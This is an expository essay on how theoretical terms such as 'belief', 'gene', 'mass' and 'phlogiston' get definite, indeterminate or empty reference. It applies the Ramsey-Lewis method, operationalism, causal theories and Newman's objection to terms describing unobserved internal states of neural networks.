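# Terms for unobserved internal states of AI systems, and whether they have definite meanings

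## How words for things nobody has observed get their meaning

Researchers describe artificial neural networks in largely borrowed terms, saying that a network has beliefs, goals or thoughts, contains features, or runs a particular algorithm. Philosophers of science call such words theoretical terms, meaning words that a theory introduces for something nobody observes directly, as biologists did with "gene" and physicists with "electron". A word's referent is the thing in the world it picks out, if there is one. Philosophers have argued for about a century over how a word gets a referent when nobody can point at the thing, and most of their answers also apply to words about networks.

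A researcher might ask a language model whether the statement "Sydney is the capital of Australia" is true, get the answer "false", and write that "the model believes the statement is false". Researchers who use "believes" this way usually mean that the network is in some state that produced the answer and would affect other answers too. The researcher's sentence is then true only if such a state exists, and nobody observes the state. If "believes" meant only that the model outputs "false", a transcript would be enough to settle whether the sentence is true. But then the belief couldn't explain the output, because the two would be the same thing, and it would make no sense to describe a model as believing one thing and asserting another. Researchers usually want to use the word for both purposes.

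### What anyone can read inside a network

A neural network performs a long calculation. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) describes the steps in a language model. The model turns each word of a prompt into a list of numbers and passes the lists through many layers. At each layer, it updates the list for a word using the lists for earlier words, so the numbers for "sat" can reflect that a cat did the sitting. From the final list, it computes a probability for every possible next word. The numbers computed along the way are called activations, and they are specific to one run on one prompt. The weights are numbers that are adjusted during training and then stay the same from prompt to prompt. They determine how each layer turns one list into the next.

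A belief in a network differs from an unobserved distant planet, because anyone with access to the network can print all of its activations. But the printout doesn't label which pattern in the numbers, if any, is the belief. David Lewis's *Reduction of Mind* (1994) gives an example that shows how much is missing. A grid of a million pixels, each light or dark, can show 2^1,000,000 different pictures. A property of pictures, such as symmetry, divides them into those that have it and those that don't, so the number of properties is 2 raised to the power 2^1,000,000. Someone who reads every pixel can work out which of these properties a picture has, but almost none of them has a name, and reading the pixels doesn't reveal which one people mean by "symmetrical". In the same way, reading the activations doesn't reveal which pattern, if any, people mean by "belief".

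Lewis (1970), in *How to Define Theoretical Terms*, describes theoretical entities as "entities we know of (at present) in a special way", namely through a theory that posits them. A theoretical entity therefore need not be ghostly or invisible.

Much of the research on networks looks for candidates that are directions in the space of a network's activations. Two activations are the coordinates of a point on a plane, and four thousand are the coordinates of a point in a space of four thousand dimensions. A direction is a line in that space along which a researcher expects some property to vary. With two activations a₁ and a₂, for example, the position along one direction is 0.6a₁ + 0.8a₂. If true statements produce high values of this sum and false ones produce low values, the direction separates them, even if neither activation does so alone.

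To find such a direction, researchers often train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from activations. In Goldstein and Levinstein's example, the probe receives a vision system's activations, but not the image itself, and predicts whether the image shows a cat. The simplest probes multiply each activation by a learned number and add up the results, which amounts to choosing a direction. A successful probe shows that the activations carry information about cats, but not that the network uses it. To test whether it does, researchers use an intervention, in which they deliberately change the activations, for example by moving them along the direction, and check whether the output changes.

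### One referent, several, or none

A theoretical term can turn out in three ways. "Light" turned out well. Physicists found that electromagnetic radiation, and nothing else, does what people had taken light to do, so the term has determinate reference.

Eighteenth-century chemists used "phlogiston" for a substance they believed burning things give off. No such substance exists, so the term refers to nothing.

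The philosopher Hartry Field made Newton's word "mass" a well-known example of a term whose reference is indeterminate. Relativity theory has two quantities where Newton had one. One stays the same however fast a body moves. The other grows with speed, and multiplying it by velocity gives the body's momentum. Newton held both that mass is independent of motion and that momentum is mass times velocity. Each modern quantity fits one of these principles and violates the other, and at low speeds the two are nearly equal, so Newton's usage doesn't settle which one his word referred to. Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, accepts the example and calls this sort of indeterminacy moderate, because the rival interpretations have so much in common. How much harm it does depends on what people want to use the word for. An engineer working on bridges can ignore it, but there is no single answer to whether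 a fast particle has more mass than a slow one.

### The Ramsey-Lewis method

The most explicit account of how a theory gives a word its referent comes from Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher who developed the first half in the 1920s, and Lewis, who added the second half about forty years later.

Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, uses a detective story to show how a theory can give meaning to the new terms it introduces. A detective tells the people gathered in a country house that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr. Body, that X was once Body's partner in the gold fields of Uganda, that Y set a bomb in the attic, and so on. Nobody in the room has heard these names before, and the detective doesn't explain them, so the audience can only use the story to work out who they refer to. If the audience then learns that the story is true of Plum,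 Peacock and Mustard, in that order, and of no other three people, they have to conclude that X is Plum. This follows from what they know and how the detective introduced the name, so they don't need to adopt it as a convenient simplification.

In general terms the method goes like this.

1. Write the theory as one long sentence, joining its parts with "and". Call the new word t and all the other words o. The theory is then T(t, o). The letter o stands for "old", not "observational": any word that people already understood will do, including "cause" and "because".
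2. Remove t and put a variable in its place: T(x, o). This is no longer a claim. It is a condition that a given thing either meets or doesn't.
3. Put "there is an x such that" in front: ∃x T(x, o). This is the Ramsey sentence. Whatever follows from the original theory in purely old words also follows from the Ramsey sentence, so prediction never required the new word.
4. Define t as the one and only thing that meets the condition: t = ιx T(x, o), where ι abbreviates "the unique".

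Ramsey stopped at the third step, which leaves the word out. The fourth step restores the word with an explicit definition. When a theory introduces several new words at once, each gets its own variable, and we look for a set of things that together fit the theory. Belief and desire are the standard example, since how a belief affects what people do depends on what they want.

Theories are rarely exactly right, so if a term referred only to something that fit its theory exactly, nearly every term in science would seem to refer to nothing. Taylor (2006), in *On How to Refer to Unobservable Entities*, repeats Philip Percival's complaint that it is absurd to hold that "electron" names nothing because current theory has the electron's mass wrong at the second decimal place. Lewis answers that a term refers to whatever fits the theory best, provided it fits closely enough. If a detective says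 Y was in the attic at 11:17, and Peacock fits the rest of the account but was there at 11:37, Y is still Peacock. There is no sharp cutoff for how close the fit must be. Lewis thought it indeterminate whether "dephlogisticated air", a phrase from the phlogiston chemists, refers to oxygen or to nothing.

This example applies the method to a toy theory of belief for a network that processes statements and outputs "true" or "false". The new term b stands for some quantity inside the network that takes a value for each statement. The theory has three sentences.

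- Evidence in the prompt for a statement raises b for that statement, and evidence against it lowers b.
- Raising b for a statement makes the output "true" more likely, and lowering b makes "false" more likely.
- When b is high for "if p then q" and high for p, b becomes high for q.

Replacing b with x throughout gives a condition with three parts. A researcher can check the first part by varying the prompt and reading activations, the second only by intervening, and the third by feeding in sets of related statements. The next example uses three imaginary networks, each with three internal quantities to consider.

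| Network | Quantity | Evidence moves it | It moves the output | It follows inferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | a₁ | yes | yes | yes |
| First | a₂ | yes | no | no |
| First | a₃ | no | yes | no |
| Second | a₁ | yes | yes | yes |
| Second | a₂ | yes | yes | yes |
| Second | a₃ | no | yes | no |
| Third | a₁ | yes | no | yes |
| Third | a₂ | no | yes | yes |
| Third | a₃ | no | yes | no |

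In the first network, only a₁ meets the whole condition, so b is a₁, and "the model believes the statement is false" is true when a₁ is low for that statement. a₂ could track the evidence very well, and a probe could read it accurately, but it still wouldn't be the belief, because changing it doesn't change the output.

In the second network, a₁ and a₂ both fit the theory. This may not matter for a long time. But suppose a₁ is high and a₂ is low for "Sherlock Holmes lived in Baker Street". Then there is no definite answer to whether the model believes the statement, and no further measurement will provide one, because both quantities already meet all the theory's conditions for a belief.

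In the third network, "belief" refers to nothing, because no single quantity both changes with the evidence and affects the output. One quantity changes with the evidence but has no effect on the output, while another affects the output but doesn't change with the evidence, perhaps because it reflects what the network memorised in training.

Nothing in the third network satisfies the whole theory, so the term is empty there. Lewis recommends allowing some slack by replacing the theory with the weaker claim that most of its sentences hold, which here means at least two of the three. In the first network, b is still a₁. In the third, both a₁ and a₂ now qualify, so the term is indeterminate instead of empty. *How to Define Theoretical Terms* notes that, in general, a stronger theory is less likely to be satisfied by several things but more likely to be satisfied by nothing. Researchers who loosen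 a definition of "belief" until some network meets it therefore increase the risk that several things in the network fit the definition.

Philosophers have disagreed about what a term names when two things satisfy its theory equally well, and Lewis changed his mind. Rudolf Carnap, who developed Ramsey's idea before Lewis, held only that if anything satisfies a theory, its new terms name something or other that does. Lewis objected in 1970 that this leaves an arbitrary choice, and concluded that a term with two equal candidates names nothing, just as "the moon of Mars" names nothing because Mars has two moons. He proposed telling people who use a theory that two different things satisfy it, and seeing whether they then call the theory false, as he predicted, or true, as Carnap's account implies. By *Reduction of Mind*, he preferred the view that such a term is ambiguous in reference. His early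 view implies that the second network has no beliefs, while his later view implies that it has them in two senses.

The quantity "a₁ on weekdays and a₂ at weekends" also satisfies all three sentences in the second network, but nobody would consider it a serious candidate. Lewis turns this reaction into the principle that things with natural boundaries are more eligible to be referents than things with arbitrary ones. The principle rules out the weekday quantity but doesn't help to choose between a₁ and a₂.

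The method also assumes that someone has decided which sentences make up T. That is easy for a detective's story but not for a word in general use. In *Theory-Dependent Terms*, Papineau (1996) says the main puzzle about theoretical definitions is that nothing seems to decide which assumptions belong to the definition and which are further beliefs about the thing. He thinks this imprecision is usually harmless, because the term has the same referent however one divides them, but that it sometimes leaves the reference open. Lewis (1997), in *Naming the Colours*, similarly concedes that for everyday theories nobody has written down, there is often no fact, not even a hidden one, about which parts are non-negotiable. Max Newman and W. V. Quine objected more radically that even a complete and agreed theory would leave reference open.

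### Measuring procedures and causes

A scientist might propose to define "belief" by how one measures it. The Harvard physicist Percy Bridgman came to this approach through his laboratory's work at pressures nearly a hundred times higher than anyone had produced before. Every known gauge broke at those pressures, which raised the question of what "pressure" meant where no instrument could register it. In *The Logic of Modern Physics*, Bridgman (1927) answered that a concept is "synonymous with the corresponding set of operations", meaning the steps used to measure it. This view became known as operationalism.

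Bridgman's main example was length. People measure a goal post with a stick, the distance to the moon by timing light, and the distance to a far star by a long chain of inference. By Bridgman's standard these are three concepts that share a word, and if two procedures agree where both apply, that is only a practical reason to keep the one name. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) casts doubt on whether he meant this as a theory of all meaning, and reports that philosophers and psychologists now mostly regard operationalism as extreme and outmoded. Einstein, whose analysis of simultaneity had inspired operationalism, didn't accept it; he saw no need for every assertion of a physical theory to have its own operational test.

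Operationalism, applied to a network, makes "belief" mean the reading of a particular probe. The term is then never empty or indeterminate, as long as somebody has specified the procedure. But two researchers who train probes on different sets of statements have two different concepts, so they can't disagree about what a model believes. A probe also can't be wrong. In the first toy network, a probe on a₂ would measure belief perfectly, by definition, even though a₂ has no influence on the network's outputs. Operationalism thus rules out the question of whether a test measures what its users say it measures, which psychologists call construct validity.

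Even if we reject Bridgman's doctrine, he was right that a word that has a meaning in one domain doesn't automatically have one in another. "Our verbal machinery has no built-in cutoff", he wrote, and grammar lets us say "believes" of people, dogs and language models alike.

In causal theories of reference, what a word refers to depends on how it was introduced and passed on. On Saul Kripke's account, as Taylor presents it, parents name a baby, other people pick up the name from them, and a chain of use links each later speaker to the child. A later speaker refers to that person even if everything the speaker believes about them is false. Words for kinds of stuff work the same way. If gold were really blue and an optical illusion had made it look yellow to everybody, we should conclude that gold is blue, not that there is no gold.

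The causal account is attractive for a young science because it lets a word keep its referent while theories change. On this account, "belief" would refer to whatever inside the network caused the outputs that led researchers to use the word. The first difficulty is that an output has many causes, including every layer, the weights and the text that shaped them, so "the cause" doesn't single one out. The second is that the account makes it hard for any term to refer to nothing. Oxygen had a large part in causing the observations that led chemists to talk of phlogiston, yet chemists concluded that phlogiston doesn't exist, not that it is oxygen.

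Taylor argues that for unobservable things the causal theory needs help from description. Parents can point at a baby when they name it, but before there was a theory of electrons, a physicist could only use a description such as "that which is causing the streak in the cloud chamber". Lewis made the same point more generally. He argued that if we write the causal connection into the theory T as one clause among others, the Ramsey-Lewis method will capture whatever the causal theory got right. The toy theory of belief already does this, since two of its three sentences are about what causes what.

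### Three views of what "belief" names

Lewis designed his method partly for mental words. He proposed treating what everyone knows about minds as a theory, with "belief", "desire" and "pain" as its new terms. The theory includes claims such as that people who see rain tend to believe it is raining, and that people who believe this and want to stay dry tend to take an umbrella. Lewis first described the theory as a collection of platitudes, and later compared it to grammar, which speakers follow without being able to write it down. A belief is then whatever inner state occupies the role described in this theory, regardless of what the state is made of. Lewis allows that the occupant might be neural activity, currents on a silicon chip, or the jangling of a vast number of beer cans, and remarks that there may soon be artificial intelligences in which states quite unlike human ones occupy the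 roles. "Belief" would have one referent in people and another in machines, and each could be definite.

Jerry Fodor held a more specific version of this view, in which the inner state is a representation built from parts, as a sentence is, and reasoning consists of operations on such representations. Goldstein and Levinstein draw several conditions from Fodor, including that the representation must help cause behaviour and that reasoning with it must follow patterns familiar from everyday psychology. They argue that language models meet these conditions for representing the world, but they do not conclude that the models have beliefs and desires, because those also require stable dispositions to act. Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein have proposed conditions that an internal state of a language model should meet to count as a belief.

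Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson instead explained belief in terms of how we interpret behaviour. Dennett proposes treating a system as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicting that it will act accordingly. If the predictions keep succeeding where no simpler approach would, the system has those beliefs, and having them consists in nothing more. Davidson emphasised that an interpreter has to work out a speaker's beliefs and the meanings of the speaker's words together, and can do so only by assuming that the speaker is right about most things. On either account, "the model believes the statement is false" is true because of a pattern in what the model does across many situations. No single quantity inside the model has to correspond to the belief, and where two interpretations predict equally well, there may be no fact about which is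 correct. The second toy network would pose little difficulty for Dennett's account. The usual objection, due to Ned Block, is that an impossibly large table of canned replies would show the same pattern and surely has no beliefs, so how a system produces its behaviour must matter.

For language models, the pattern view raises the practical question of whether their outputs are consistent enough across contexts to form a pattern. Goldstein and Levinstein find the behaviour of models in games to be suggestive but not decisive evidence of one.

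The third view is that there may be no such thing as a belief. The best-known argument for it from neural networks is in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, by William Ramsey (not Frank Ramsey), Stich and Garon (1990). They start from the premise that everyday psychology requires beliefs to have content, to cause things, and to be separate from one another. Separateness means that a person can forget where the car keys are and forget nothing else, and that it makes sense to ask which belief led to an action. Suppose Alice wants to send some e-mail and talk to her research assistant, and believes she can do either at the office. When she goes there, she may be acting on her belief about the assistant and not on her belief about e-mail.

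Ramsey and colleagues then built a small network, Network A, with sixteen input units, four hidden units between input and output, and one output unit. They trained it to judge sixteen statements such as "Dogs have fur", until its output was above 0.9 for every true one and below 0.1 for every false one. It also judged "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales" correctly, though neither was in its training. But no part of the network stored any one statement, and every weight contributed to many of the answers. They therefore argued that it made no sense to ask whether the stored information that dogs have fur had played a role in some other answer. They trained a second network, Network B, on the same statements plus one more. Its weights differed from Network A's throughout, and nothing in the differences corresponded to the added statement. They concluded that if human memory works like this,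 there are no beliefs, but they took no position on whether it does.

The inference from "nothing in the network matches the old theory" to "beliefs do not exist" is less secure than the experiment. Astronomers before Copernicus were badly wrong about the planets, but the planets still existed. Ramsey and colleagues accept this. They say that whether a new theory corrects an old one or shows that its subject matter does not exist depends on how much the two theories differ, which is "bound to be a judgment call". Lewis's "near enough" has the same vague boundary.

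The output unit of their Network A multiplies each of the four hidden activations by a weight and adds up the results, as a simple probe does. So there is a direction they did not look for in the space of hidden activations, and it separates the statements the network counts as true from those it counts as false. Pushing the activations along this direction changes the answer. Network A therefore has a candidate for the state of counting a statement as true but none for a separately stored belief that dogs have fur, though everyday psychology uses the word "belief" for both.

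## The argument that invented terms lose a definite referent

Everyday psychology never had to separate the two uses of "belief" that do not coincide in Network A. A word coined for a single unobserved thing can end up in a similar position, and there is an argument that such words tend to. Philosophers and psychologists have published parts of this argument over the past century, but nobody seems to have published the whole, about AI or anything else, so the version below is a reconstruction.

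1. An explanation has a gap. Something happens that the known causes don't account for.
2. Somebody coins a word for whatever fills the gap.
3. Nobody has any contact with the filler apart from the effects they want it to explain.
4. Different users of the word attach different further claims to it.
5. No test decides between those claims.
6. The word therefore ends up with many candidate referents or with none.

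The fourth step comes from *On a Distinction Between Hypothetical Constructs and Intervening Variables*, by the psychologists MacCorquodale and Meehl (1948). For the first two steps, they quote the philosopher A. C. Benjamin, who said that scientists sometimes connect their observations by inventing a "substance or process or idea" and adding it to what they have observed. Bertrand Russell thought the third step was true of everything we don't perceive. In *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, Newman (1928) drew a conclusion from Russell's view that is close to the fifth step, and Quine reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. For the last step, Field gave the standard example of a word with two candidate referents, and "phlogiston" is the standard example of a word with none. The whole process can be called "drift".

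### How a word picks up surplus meaning

In the 1940s, American psychologists used terms such as "drive" and "habit strength" to explain how rats learn, but disagreed about whether these terms named anything inside the rat. MacCorquodale and Meehl divided such terms into two kinds. An intervening variable only summarises measurements. They counted electrical resistance as one, because a wire's resistance just describes how much current flows at a given voltage. A hypothetical construct, such as the electron, implies that something unobserved exists.

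The main example is the psychologist Clark Hull's term "habit strength". Hull calculated it from four things an experimenter can measure: the size of the reward (w), the delay before the reward (t), the time between the signal and the response (t′), and the number of rewarded trials (N).

H = M(1 − e^(−kw)) · e^(−jt) · e^(−ut′) · (1 − e^(−iN))

M, k, j, u and i are constants that come from fitting the equation to data. If "habit strength" means only the right-hand side of the equation, asking whether habit strength exists is the same as asking whether the equation fits the rats' behaviour. MacCorquodale and Meehl counted fifteen equivalent ways of grouping the factors into named variables, and no grouping is more correct than the others. But a psychologist may also take "habit strength" to mean some physical change in the rat's nervous system. That claim could be false even if the equation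 fits perfectly. MacCorquodale and Meehl called this extra content "surplus meaning", a phrase they took from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach.

MacCorquodale and Meehl accepted that a term could have surplus meaning. The hypothesis that a gas consists of small colliding particles implies that its pressure times its volume stays constant at a fixed temperature. Nobody can derive the particles from that law, but physicists would not want to do without them. MacCorquodale and Meehl objected when a word was introduced without surplus meaning and acquired it later without anyone announcing the change. Psychoanalysts might introduce "libido" as a general name for sexual needs. In their later explanations, libido flows, gets dammed up, returns to earlier channels and turns into anxiety. Each explanation relies on a property that the definition didn't mention and that nobody had to defend, because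 it was never proposed as a hypothesis.

MacCorquodale and Meehl used anatomy to check the concept of libido. Anatomists know of no pipes in the nervous system through which libido could flow as a fluid. MacCorquodale and Meehl thought it possible but unlikely that some undiscovered neural process follows the same pattern. On their account, "libido" refers to something when it names a group of needs, but probably not when it names something that flows.

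Researchers can delay this drift in meaning by defining a term through a specific procedure for the length of one study. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026), which concerns simulations of people, describes such a definition as equivalent to the construct only "within the bounds of the experiment". That equivalence no longer holds when a reader remembers the word but forgets the procedure.

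A theorem of the logician Evert Beth makes the link between surplus meaning and multiple candidates more exact. *Definability and Interpolation in Philosophy* (2026) applies it to scientific theories. If the observable facts always fix what a theoretical word refers to, then the theory implies an explicit definition of the word in observational vocabulary. A hypothetical construct has no such definition. So for theories in standard first-order logic, two different referents must both satisfy the theory under some possible set of observable facts. Those need not be the facts of our world, so surplus meaning makes several candidates possible but doesn't guarantee them.

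### Rabbits and cities

Quine imagined a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The obvious translation is "rabbit", but "undetached rabbit parts" also fits, because nobody can point at a rabbit without pointing at its parts. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but would first have to translate "same", and could do so in a way that suits either translation of "gavagai". Quine concluded that there is no fact about which translation is right.

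In *The Inscrutability of Reference*, Williams (2005) examines more radical arguments, on which there is no fact about whether "London" refers to London or to Sydney. We can swap the referents of "London" and "Sydney" and reinterpret the rest of the language to compensate. Suppose we call each city the other's partner, and everything else its own partner. We then reinterpret "is in England" so that it applies to anything whose partner is in England. "London is in England" is still true, because "London" now refers to Sydney, and Sydney's partner is London. If we reinterpret every other predicate in the same way, every sentence keeps its truth value.

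These arguments support the drift argument less than they seem to. They apply even to "rabbit" and "London", which name things people can observe directly. If they work, they work for nearly every word, so they can't explain why "libido" should have a less definite referent than "rabbit". Williams regards them as problems for particular philosophical accounts of meaning, not for every account. The drift argument needs a reason to think that evidence does less to settle what invented terms refer to.

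### Newman's objection

Max Newman's objection to Bertrand Russell comes closer to providing one. In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Russell argued that we know unperceived things only through their effects on us, and that from these effects we can infer only the structure of the unperceived world. Two systems have the same structure if we can pair off their members so that related members of one always correspond to related members of the other. For example, a group of people, some of whom know each other, has the same structure as a map with a dot for each person and a line between any two who know each other.

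One of Newman's examples is a group of four people in which each knows exactly two of the others, so that a map of who knows whom is a ring. Suppose a scientist tells us only that there are four unobserved things and that some relation or other arranges them in a ring. We learn only that there are four things, because for any four things there is a relation that does this. Take a teaspoon, the Moon, the number seven and Napoleon. We can define a relation that holds between the teaspoon and the Moon, the Moon and seven, seven and Napoleon, and Napoleon and the teaspoon, and between no other pairs. Any four things can form three different rings in this way.

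Newman anticipated the objection that a mere list of pairs isn't a real relation. If we label the teaspoon "north", the Moon "east", seven "south" and Napoleon "west", then having neighbouring labels on the compass is a relation that isn't a list, and it produces the same ring. In *The Concept of Structure in The Analysis of Matter*, Demopoulos and Friedman explain why this method always works and extend Newman's result to theories that include observational words. A theory's Ramsey sentence, which replaces the theoretical words with variables, is true as long as the theory's observable predictions are true and the world contains the right number of things. After Newman, Hilary Putnam published a very similar argument.

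Russell conceded at once in a letter to Newman in April 1928. In the version printed in his autobiography, he called his own statements "either false or trivial" and said he was "somewhat ashamed" not to have noticed. Landini (2017) argues in *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy* that a crucial "not" is missing from the printed letter, so it may not accurately show how much Russell conceded. Russell also wrote that he had always assumed that perceived and unperceived events can be next to each other in space and time.

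That assumption points to the remedy, which is to specify the relation. "The relation of sharing a wall arranges these four offices in a ring" is false if the offices are in a row. Papineau says that a theoretical definition must use already understood words for physical links, such as "causes", because otherwise unintended interpretations will satisfy it. The toy theory of belief meets this requirement. By contrast, someone who says only that a network's activations share a structure with something else, without specifying which relation between them counts, has said very little. For the same reason, unrestricted mappings can fit any algorithm to a network.

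Not everyone thinks Newman refuted Russell. *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!* (Lutz, 2017) gives another reading, on which Russell thought we know how the relations between objects are structured and only don't know which objects they are. On that reading, our knowledge is far from trivial.

### Two candidates for one word

Newton's "mass" has two modern successors, one that stays constant and one that grows with speed. The example comes from Field's *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973). On this view, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it, the Newtonians' word referred partially to both quantities and determinately to neither. We can still call "The Sun has more mass than the Earth" true, because it is true whichever quantity we choose. But "A body's mass is the same at every speed" has no definite truth value, because it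 is true of one quantity and false of the other.

The example is open to dispute. In *The Newtonian limit of relativity theory and the rationality of theory change*, Rivadulla argues against Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend that special relativity supports treating mass as a characteristic property of an object. If this is right, "mass" may have had one referent throughout.

Even if Field is right about "mass", its two candidate referents did not come from drift. Newtonians largely agreed about mass, and the word had two candidates because their theory had one quantity where the world has two. A word can therefore lack a definite referent, as the last step of the argument concludes, without the drift described in the fourth step.

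One can also accept the fourth step without accepting the last. Papineau sorts the claims people make with a word into those that definitely belong to its definition, those that perhaps do, and those that definitely don't. The word has a definite referent if exactly one thing satisfies the definite claims and that thing also satisfies the doubtful ones. Suppose the definition of "atom" includes the claims that atoms are the smallest parts of matter that chemists can separate, that each element has its own kind, and that they combine in simple whole-number ratios. One chemist thinks the definition also includes the claim that atoms have nuclei, and another doesn't. They are still talking about the same things, because the things that satisfy the first three claims do have nuclei. So disagreement over what a word means can make its referent indefinite only when more than one thing fits the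 agreed claims, or when whatever fits them doesn't fit the disputed ones.

Papineau thinks "belief" could turn out to be a case of the second kind. If it is unclear whether beliefs must by definition have a certain internal causal structure, and nothing in the brain has that structure, then it is indeterminate whether beliefs exist. Stephen Stich, who co-wrote the argument from Network A against beliefs, later also came to think there was no fact of the matter about whether such networks show that beliefs don't exist.

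### Ideas as mere signifiers

In 2020 Jessica Taylor, a former AI alignment researcher, described a more extreme outcome, in which an idea loses all connection to experience but remains in use as a "mere signifier". She was writing about the physical world, not AI. Critics of an earlier essay of hers had said that things may exist that nobody can refer to, so limits on what we can refer to are not limits on what exists. She replied that this claim is absurd because the phrase "things nobody can refer to" is itself an attempt to refer to them. She then compared the idea of a physical world beyond all observation to Kant's things-in-themselves. She wrote that ideas such as God, physics and objectivity can lose their connection to the abilities that relate ideas to experience, and then persist as a form of control that nobody can show to be wrong.

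Several people replied that we can refer to a class even if we can't refer to each of its members individually. There are more real numbers than possible names, so most real numbers can't have names, but mathematicians still make true statements about all of them. Jessica Taylor agreed that the real numbers are definable as a whole, but said that "the objective world" is meant to pick out one particular thing. Another reply was that whether something can be referred to depends on who is trying. A simulated person in a closed program can't point at the programmer but can imagine a world with a programmer in it, and an outsider who could see both would recognise who the imagined programmer stood for.

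She defended her claim about mere signifiers the least. One commenter objected that she had declared such ideas unfalsifiable without showing that they were. She replied that she had not written that passage to persuade people who rejected the rest of the essay. Her essay therefore gives the drift argument a vivid description of its last step, but little evidence that words often reach it.

She also made a point against drift. People in the past could have referred to modern discoveries as "the things that will be known in 500 years." That phrase is only somewhat vague, because someone could eventually find out what it referred to. Early geneticists used the word "gene" in much the same way.

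### Phlogiston and the gene

The case of phlogiston fits the argument closely up to the fourth step. Chemists used phlogiston to explain burning and why metals crumble to a powder, or calx, when roasted, and for a long time nobody had any independent contact with it. They later described it in different ways. When weighing showed that metals get heavier as they turn to calx, some chemists suggested that phlogiston makes bodies lighter. Others, including Richard Kirwan, identified it with inflammable air, which we now call hydrogen.

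Experiments could test whether phlogiston existed. Antoine Lavoisier heated metals in sealed vessels and found that the total weight stayed the same, while the metal gained weight by taking up part of the air. Chemists eventually gave up phlogiston because results like these counted against it. The term "phlogiston" refers to nothing, but chemists could show this only because the people who used it made claims definite enough to be wrong.

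The philosopher Philip Kitcher argues that even here a single verdict on a whole vocabulary is too crude. In 1774 Joseph Priestley heated the red calx of mercury and collected a gas that he later called "dephlogisticated air". On Kitcher's account, what the phrase referred to depended on how Priestley was using it each time. He referred to oxygen when he used it for the gas he had collected and breathed, but to nothing when he used it for whatever air had lost its phlogiston. This explains how Priestley could report real discoveries in the language of a false theory.

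Schurz (2011), in *Structural correspondence, indirect reference, and partial truth*, claims more generally that if an old theory succeeded in some area and a newer theory succeeds there too, then under natural conditions some of the old theory's expressions correspond to expressions in the new one. Phlogiston is one of the paper's two examples. Where a phlogiston chemist wrote that a calx takes up phlogiston, a modern chemist would usually write that it gives up oxygen.

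Whether scientists keep a word can also depend on more than the facts. Papineau compares "caloric" with "electricity". Scientists once thought both words referred to fluids that flow between bodies, and later found that neither did. We still say that electricity exists, but not that caloric does. Papineau suspects that the difference depends on whether the scientists who revised a theory wanted to present themselves as continuing a tradition or breaking with it. Whether a word survives is therefore weak evidence about whether it had a definite referent all along.

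The word "gene," by contrast, gained a definite referent over time. Wilhelm Johannsen coined it in 1909 for whatever in the reproductive cells accounts for the patterns of inheritance Gregor Mendel had found, and deliberately left open what that was. In his Nobel lecture in 1934, Thomas Hunt Morgan said that geneticists still didn't agree on whether genes were real or fictitious, and that it made no difference to their experiments. At that point, someone could have used the drift argument to predict that "gene" would never have a definite referent.

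By then, though, geneticists had found other ways to study the gene. In 1913 Alfred Sturtevant, a student of Morgan's, had used breeding results to work out the order of several genes on a fruit fly chromosome. Genes on the same chromosome tend to be inherited together, but chromosomes swap segments, which separates genes more often the further apart they are. Suppose A and B separate in 3% of offspring, and B and C in 5%. If genes lie in a line, A and C should separate in about 8% if B is between them, or about 2% if A is between B and C. A rate of 20% would have counted against the idea that genes lie in a line. In 1927 Hermann Muller showed that X-rays cause mutations. In 1944 Oswald Avery and two colleagues reported that DNA from one strain of bacteria could permanently change the inherited traits of another.

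These methods did not have to agree. MacCorquodale and Meehl make this point about electric current, which scientists can measure by the silver it deposits or by how far it deflects a needle. The two measurements could have given different answers, so when they match, we learn something about the world and not just about our definitions. For the gene, breeding, radiation and chemistry all led to the same material.

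The word "gene" still does not have exactly one referent because, as Papineau notes, several kinds of stretch of DNA meet the undisputed criteria for being a gene. For instance, biologists might disagree about whether the regions that switch a gene on and off are part of it. This ambiguity does less harm than it would have in 1909, because biologists can now say exactly which stretch of DNA they mean.

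### Three replies

The causal theory of reference is a reply to the fourth step, since it holds that what a word refers to doesn't depend on the claims its users attach to it. *Meaning and Reference* (Putnam, 1973) is one of the main early statements of the theory. On this view, "gene" would have referred to the same thing from 1909 onwards, however much geneticists disagreed.

But the causal theory works best where people have a sample to point at. When somebody coins a word to fill a gap in an explanation, they usually have no sample, only the effects. Papineau notes that physicists introduced "positron", "neutrino" and "quark" before any experiment had revealed these particles. Kuhn objected that scientists sometimes rename whole groups of things at once, so the first use of a word may not settle what later users mean. The third step is also a problem for the causal theory.

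Lewis instead denies that the last step follows from the fifth. If natural candidates are more eligible than arbitrary ones, such as the relation that joined the teaspoon to the Moon, then reference can be definite even if no test will ever show which candidate is right. Newman had considered something like this and rejected it because he thought it absurd to treat the "importance" of a relation as one of the basic qualities of the world. In the same year, Carnap had proposed making the idea of a natural relation a basic concept of logic, and Demopoulos and Friedman side with Newman against him. Lewis accepted the consequence Newman objected to and treated naturalness as a real feature of the world.

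If Lewis is right, naturalness answers Newman's objection and rules out most of Quine's odd translations. It helps less with the words most at risk of drift. The two successors of Newtonian mass both appear in the laws of physics, so neither is obviously more natural. Psychological states are far removed from basic physics, and it isn't clear how to compare two of them for naturalness. Williams objects that, on views like Lewis's, an interpretation on which our words refer to numbers might count as simpler than the one we intend. Even where naturalness settles what a word refers to, it doesn't give researchers a way to find out.

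Ian Hacking disputes the third step. He watched physicists at Stanford change the charge on a metal ball by spraying it with electrons or positrons, and concluded that "if you can spray them, then they are real." Once people can use something as a tool to produce new effects, they have contact with it beyond the effects they first wanted to explain. Muller's X-rays and Avery's DNA gave geneticists this kind of contact. Critics say that Hacking's test is too strict, because it excludes things we can observe but not manipulate, and too lenient, because apparent manipulation can be spurious.

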